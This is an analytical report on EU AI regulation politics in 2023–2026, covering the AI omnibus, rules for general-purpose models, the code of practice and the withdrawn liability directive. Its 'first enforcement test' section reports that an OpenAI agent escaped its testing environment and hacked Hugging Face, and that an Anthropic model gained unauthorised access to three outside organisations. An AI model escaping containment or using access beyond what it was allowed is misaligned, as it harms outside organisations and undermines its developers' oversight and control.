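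The argument about standards is convincing for providers, who would have had to test and document their systems without knowing what counted as enough. It is much weaker for employers, because a company doesn't need a technical standard to tell its staff that it is about to use AI on them. The omnibus still postponed that duty along with the others.

### What the negotiators changed

Agence Europe reported that Benifei was now a shadow rapporteur for the internal market committee and Vigenin was one for the civil liberties committee. Kokalari and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew, led the work.

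The European Parliament adopted its position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The Commission had wanted to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards, but MEPs set fixed dates instead. They also limited the use of sensitive personal data for detecting bias to cases of strict necessity, and added a ban on "nudifier" apps. S&D had 136 members three months later, well above the 45 votes against, so it evidently did not oppose the text as a group.

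Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks, as reported in Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*. The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, policing and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. The deal kept the duty to register systems that providers judge not to be high-risk.

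Since 2 December 2026, the new ban has applied to AI that produces child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Providers may not sell systems that are designed for this purpose, or systems that can foreseeably be used for it and that lack reasonable safeguards. Users break the law if they set out to make such material.

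Postponement also exempts more products permanently. Under the 2024 Act, most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. The omnibus moved that cut-off 16 months later for listed uses such as hiring, and clarified that the exemption covers later copies of the same model. If the retailer's hiring software first goes on sale in November 2027 and does not change significantly, the retailer could buy it in 2029 and have none of the high-risk duties listed above. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

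### Machines at work

AI safety components in machinery no longer fall directly under the high-risk rules. Germany had pushed for this change, and in *AI trilogue* (2026) the Greens/EFA blamed the delay in the final talks on Chancellor Friedrich Merz's attempt to exempt German industry. Kokalari told Agence Europe that Parliament had sought to move 12 product laws out of the Act's direct scope, but that the Council had accepted only machinery.

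In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (2026), Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation illustrate the risk to workers with a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person, for reasons nobody can establish. They fear that the Commission, which has until August 2028 to add AI requirements to the machinery rules, will weaken them.

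AI in machinery has the same start date as AI in other products, so the timing is not a special concession. The greater concern is that the omnibus tells the Commission to carry over the technical requirements and several duties on providers, but not Article 26. An employer that introduces an AI-controlled forklift will therefore have no duty under the AI Act to inform its drivers, unless the system also falls under another high-risk use, such as monitoring their performance. EU health and safety law still requires consultation on the risks of new technology.

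### Why S&D voted for it

Parliament approved the deal on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. S&D members voted 114 to 4 in favour, with 11 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that French Socialists largely abstained.

In the plenary debate, Vigenin explained the group's support by saying that S&D had helped protect the Act's main achievements, Fakti.bg reported. He cited the nudifier ban and the duty on companies to train their staff, and said the group had not let anyone weaken the rules on transparency, supervision and fundamental rights.

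The nudifier ban is a real gain, but the Greens and Renew promoted it too, Renew in *AI Omnibus deal puts an end to "nudifiers"* (Rolland-Calligaro, 2026). The training duty survived in a weaker form. The 2024 Act required companies to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among staff, a duty S&D had listed as one of its successes. Companies must now only "support" the development of AI literacy, and need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

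Vigenin's account also leaves open the main question about the group's change of position. In November the group had opposed any change to the Act, but seven months later it voted to delay the Act's central rules, by 16 months for the listed uses and by 12 for AI in regulated products. It had a practical reason to accept a deal by June, because without one the rules for the listed uses would have started in August with no standards in place. It also had little power to stop the deal, which would still have passed by 309 votes to 182 if all 129 S&D members who voted had opposed it and no other votes had changed. Negotiating for improvements was therefore defensible, but the group did not get the result it had demanded.

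In *The AI Omnibus*, Naranjo of the rights group Liberties objected that the EU had changed the law without an impact assessment and delayed protections before they could take effect. He also warned that companies might treat a data protection check as a substitute for a fundamental rights assessment. The new text is milder than he suggests. It allows deployers to reuse parts of a data protection assessment that already meet the Act's requirements, but it doesn't require them to do so, and it keeps the remaining questions in the fundamental rights assessment.

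Business groups and the right wanted more simplification. The technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the machinery exemption but called the deal a "missed opportunity" for makers of medical technology, who still face overlapping rules, according to AI Law Wiki's *News EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026* (2026). Pisonero Hernández reported in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that the European Conservatives and Reformists mostly abstained because they thought the simplification did not go far enough. Renew made the same complaint but mostly voted in favour. The Greens and The Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act, though most Greens voted for the deal.

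## General-purpose AI: binding rules, self-regulation and liability

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its use. Software that screened job applicants, for example, was high-risk because employers would use it to decide whom to hire. A model that could write a poem, a contract or a computer virus had no single use, so the proposal barely covered it. The main relevant duties were to tell people when they were talking to a machine and to disclose deepfakes, which are realistic but fake images, audio or video.

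This gap became hard to ignore after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Millions of people used the same model for homework, programming and legal questions, and other companies built products on it. A small firm that turned the model into a hiring tool would have had to meet all the duties for high-risk systems without knowing how OpenAI had trained or tested it. The Council's position of December 2022 extended some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the details for later. MEPs decided to regulate the models themselves.

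### The letter of April 2023

Twelve MEPs announced this plan in *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). They were responding to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wanted a six-month pause in the development of powerful AI. The MEPs shared some of its concerns but found parts of the letter alarmist and did not call for a pause.

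They promised rules "specifically tailored to foundation models" within the AI Act. They asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and US President Joe Biden to convene a summit to agree on principles for developing, controlling and deploying very powerful AI. They urged companies to be more open with regulators and to keep control of the systems they were building, and asked undemocratic countries to show restraint.

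Benifei and Vitanov signed for S&D, alongside members of Renew, the EPP, the Greens and the European Conservatives and Reformists. Rules for AI models therefore had support well beyond the centre-left from the start, unlike the ban on live facial recognition.

### What the mandate required

Parliament's June 2023 mandate defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, as Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament’s AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* reports. Under Article 28b, a provider would have had to do the following before releasing one:

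- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law
- check the training data for suitability and bias
- test the model's performance, safety and cybersecurity
- give companies building on the model the documentation they needed
- register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video, would also have had to build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used for training. The law firm Sidley noted in *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) that the article applied to providers, not users.

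These duties applied to every foundation model, whether it came from a university or from Google. Another law firm, Fieldfisher, wrote in *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* that the May 2023 draft would probably have forced models such as GPT-3 and PaLM 2 off the market immediately.

### The case for regulating only uses

On 18 November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for AI models. They argued that the risks lay "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself", according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. The same model can be harmless in a video game and dangerous in a hospital, and the company that chooses the use is often best placed to judge the danger.

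The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, documents describing a model's capabilities and limits. There would be no sanctions at first, but governments could introduce them later if companies broke the code. Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a republished Reuters report, adds that the three governments opposed "un-tested norms". That was a reasonable worry, since there was no agreed way to measure the safety of a foundation model.

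They were also worried about competition. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, said Europe had to regulate applications and not the technology if it wanted to play in "the top AI league worldwide". Germany had a promising developer in Aleph Alpha and France had one in Mistral, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister, led Mistral's lobbying, as Meyer (2023) reported in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*. European industry lobbied hard against rules for models, while the creative sector wanted them, largely because it hoped to find out whose work the developers had used.

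The main weakness of the governments' argument was that it placed responsibility on companies that could not fulfil it. A firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model can test the tool, but it cannot inspect the training data or repair a flaw in the model. If the flaw affects thousands of products, having the developer fix it once is also more efficient.

### From a walkout to a deal

Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting with the Council and the Commission in mid-November in protest at the three governments' position, according to Silicon UK. Benifei told reporters on 15 November that negotiators might break the deadlock by taking foundation models out of the text and leaving them to a future AI body and to implementing acts, detailed rules that the Commission adopts later. But he said that "delegating is not the desired scenario".

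Two days later, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Benifei said this showed that "we cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders". The dismissal was good evidence that a leading developer's management could change suddenly, but it revealed little about the dangers of the models.

Like S&D, Voss of the EPP rejected the joint paper. He argued that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which Parliament was asking for.

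On 27 November Parliament's negotiators offered to accept a code of conduct if the law also set basic duties for all models and binding rules on testing and cybersecurity for those posing systemic risks (risks that could affect society on a large scale). Spain replied for the Council that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

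Spain had favoured a tiered system before the three governments objected. In an October note to the other governments (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023), it suggested basic transparency for all foundation models and stricter duties for "very capable" ones. The negotiators returned to a similar system when they settled the model rules in the December trilogue. Baccini's *22 hours not enough* (2023) reports that, just before the talks began, Benifei had named safety checks for the most powerful models as a significant disagreement.

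### The final rules

The Act puts binding duties on all providers of general-purpose models and further duties on those whose models pose systemic risk. Providers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. France, Germany and Italy had wanted a code instead of binding duties, but under the Act the code is a way to meet those duties.

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A computer performing a billion billion operations a second would take almost four months to do this. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance because of its capabilities or number of users, and can change the threshold as technology develops.

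The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure, and a developer can predict it before training starts. But it is only a rough guide to danger, because a more efficient method can produce an equally capable model with less computing power. Spain's note acknowledged this problem.

| Subject | Mandate, June 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | All foundation models | Only models with systemic risk |
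| Testing | All models, for example with independent experts | Evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), only for models with systemic risk |
| Training data | Checks for suitability and bias | Documentation of the data, but no general duty to correct bias |
| Copyright | Public summary of protected training material | Public summary of all training content, and a policy for complying with copyright law |
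| Illegal content | Safeguards in generative models | No specific duty on model providers |
| Serious incidents | No duty in Article 28b | Report to the AI Office, for models with systemic risk |
| Open-source models | Same duties as other models | Exempt from most documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk |
| Maximum fine | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher |

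Parliament gave up the most on how widely the rules apply. A provider whose model falls below the systemic-risk tier has no duty under this chapter to assess its effect on fundamental rights. In exchange, the strictest duties apply to the companies best able to afford compliance, and the final law is tougher on incidents and fines than Parliament's mandate. Parliament said in its press release on the deal that its negotiators had "managed to secure" the stricter tier. That claim is fair, because less than two weeks earlier the Council's negotiators had refused anything beyond codes.

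### Labels and deepfakes

The final law's labelling rules also went further than the mandate's. The mandate required people who published deepfakes to disclose that the content was artificial and, where possible, to name who made it. The final law dropped the naming requirement but added a duty on providers of generative systems to mark their output in a form that software can detect. Spain's October note had proposed making AI output detectable.

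If a political campaign uses an image generator to show a rival taking a bribe, the campaign must tell viewers that the image is artificial, and the provider must have designed the generator to put a hidden mark in its images. If the work is evidently satirical or artistic, a less intrusive disclosure is enough. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

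These rules began to apply in August 2026, though the AI omnibus gave extra time to add the marks to providers whose generators were already on the market. They will mostly help with honest users, since a determined fraudster can use a tool that leaves no mark.

### An office inside the Commission

Parliament's mandate would have created an AI Office as an independent EU body with its own legal personality. It would have monitored foundation models and coordinated national authorities, which would have done most of the enforcement. The final law instead made the AI Office part of the Commission and gave the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

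Spain argued in its note that the Commission already had relevant staff and expertise, and that using its administration would avoid the cost of a new body. It also suggested a levy on the largest developers to pay for extra staff, but the final Act does not include one.

On enforcement, Parliament gave up independence but got a stronger regulator. An independent body would have been better protected from political pressure than the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States, home to most of the largest developers, and has been trying to simplify EU law. But the body Parliament proposed would have had few powers of its own, whereas the Commission can demand documents, test models, impose fines and order a provider to withdraw a model.

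### The code of practice

In 2024 the internal market and civil liberties committees set up a joint group to monitor how the Commission applied the Act, with Benifei and McNamara as co-chairs. The group can question officials and draw attention to problems, but it cannot amend the code of practice or order an investigation.

Independent experts drafted the code for the AI Office. In March 2025, Benifei and other MEPs who had worked on the Act wrote to Virkkunen to object to the third draft, which made it optional to consider several risks, including those to fundamental rights and democracy. They argued that a code could not narrow a law that Parliament and the Council had agreed on.

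The final code, published in July 2025, partly met their objection. Companies that sign it must consider risks to fundamental rights and society when they look for systemic risks. But the code automatically treats only four risks as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company can therefore still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk to fundamental rights.

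The code also covers how companies organise their safety work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies must decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors their management, and who provides assurance that it works. They must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

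### The first enforcement test

The rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said in an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that the Commission sent companies requests for information about three weeks later. He cited a report by the news service MLex that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

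The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned incidents over the summer. An OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. Virkkunen said the office was asking about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitored the use of their models.

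Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from "the development" of those models as well as their use. If the exemption takes precedence, the Act may not apply to an unreleased model, however much damage it does during testing.

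The incidents also weaken the argument that France, Germany and Italy made in 2023, because the agents caused harm while their developers were testing them, before any customer had chosen an application.

According to Bot Mutiny, Euronews sees the two cases as the first test of how far the Act reaches. Voss has already criticised the Commission's enforcement, saying that companies do not do enough to avoid losing control of their models.

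### What the liability directive would have changed

Fines go to public budgets and do not compensate people who are harmed. The Commission therefore proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make it easier for those people to sue.

Suppose hiring software wrongly ranks a qualified applicant last because its provider failed to check the training data, and she does not get the job. In most national systems she must prove that the provider was at fault, that she suffered a loss, and that the fault caused it, but the provider holds the evidence about the data and the model.

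The directive would have helped her in two ways:

- If her claim was plausible and the provider refused to hand over evidence about a high-risk system, a court could have ordered it to do so. If it still refused, the court would have presumed that the provider had broken its duty of care.
- Once she had established the fault, the court could have presumed that it led to the bad ranking, if that was reasonably likely.

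She would still have had to show that she lost the job because of the ranking, and the provider could have rebutted both presumptions. The directive made fault easier to prove but still required proof of it.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so formally on 6 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission saw little chance of agreement among governments and was also trying to simplify EU law to make Europe more competitive. Fault-based claims now depend on national law, as the law firm Baker McKenzie notes.

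Parliament did not divide neatly by group. Voss, who was responsible for the directive in the legal affairs committee, argued that one set of rules could replace 27 national ones, according to Stieffatre's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. He and Benifei wrote a joint letter against the withdrawal, which MLex's *AI Liability Directive withdrawal in EU triggers concern over legal gaps* (2025) summarises. But Kosma Złotowski of the European Conservatives and Reformists rejected the whole text. In December 2025 the legal affairs committee voted against challenging the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

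### The attempt to bring it back

The summer's incidents revived the issue. MEPs called for the directive's return in parliamentary question E-10-2026-003743, and Benifei argued for it in his October interview with Tech Policy Press. He said the AI Act contains no general system of civil liability, and that victims still struggle to prove fault and causation, particularly when an AI system makes decisions autonomously. Soares (2026) reports both the question and the interview in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*.

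In the plenary debate of 22 October 2026, S&D vice-president Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Commissioner Jozef Síkela replied that the Commission had supported the directive but had met "big reluctance" in the Council. He added that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability. Kokalari, for the EPP, said the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that she accused the Greens and Socialists of living on "a completely different planet" while "screaming for more regulation".

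Síkela's answer works for some victims. The revised product liability rules, which cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and do not require proof of fault, so someone injured by a defective AI-controlled machine can use them. The rules cover death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a lost job opportunity, so they do not help the rejected job applicant. They do not help a hacked company either, because only individuals can claim.

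The old directive would not fully solve the second problem either. Its power to order the disclosure of evidence covered only high-risk systems, and a general-purpose agent is not automatically high-risk. S&D and the Greens say they want AI companies to be liable like other manufacturers, which suggests liability without proof of fault. A study published by Parliament in July 2025 found both the product rules and the withdrawn directive insufficient, and recommended this kind of liability for high-risk systems (Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*). S&D would need a new proposal to get the liability it describes, and the governments that resisted the weaker directive would have to accept it.

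### A model for the world?

In the S&D Group's *S&Ds on AI governance*, published on the day of the debate, Agius Saliba called the Act "the world’s first-ever regulation on Artificial Intelligence" and said the EU had "led the way". China had rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI before the Act became law, so the "first-ever" claim is true only if it means a general law covering AI across the economy.

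There is some evidence for the second. South Korea passed a general AI law in December 2024 that, like the EU's, puts special duties on high-impact uses and on models trained with very large amounts of computing power. But similar rules do not prove that one country copied another, and the EU has since postponed parts of its own law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described a turn away from the EU's "celebrated role as a regulatory power" and warned that deregulation could damage its credibility. The S&D Group said in its statement that it had opposed "deregulation disguised as simplification" in the omnibus, but did not mention that most of its members had voted for the final text.

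Agius Saliba also called for a Global Forum bringing together the United States, China and other technological powers. The proposal resembles the summit that Benifei and his colleagues requested in 2023, except that it includes China from the outset. Síkela pointed to existing forums such as the G7, the G20 and the United Nations summits. Also in the debate, Lagodinsky proposed a binding treaty modelled on arms control, and Voss wanted international inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency and mandatory testing before AI systems reach the market.
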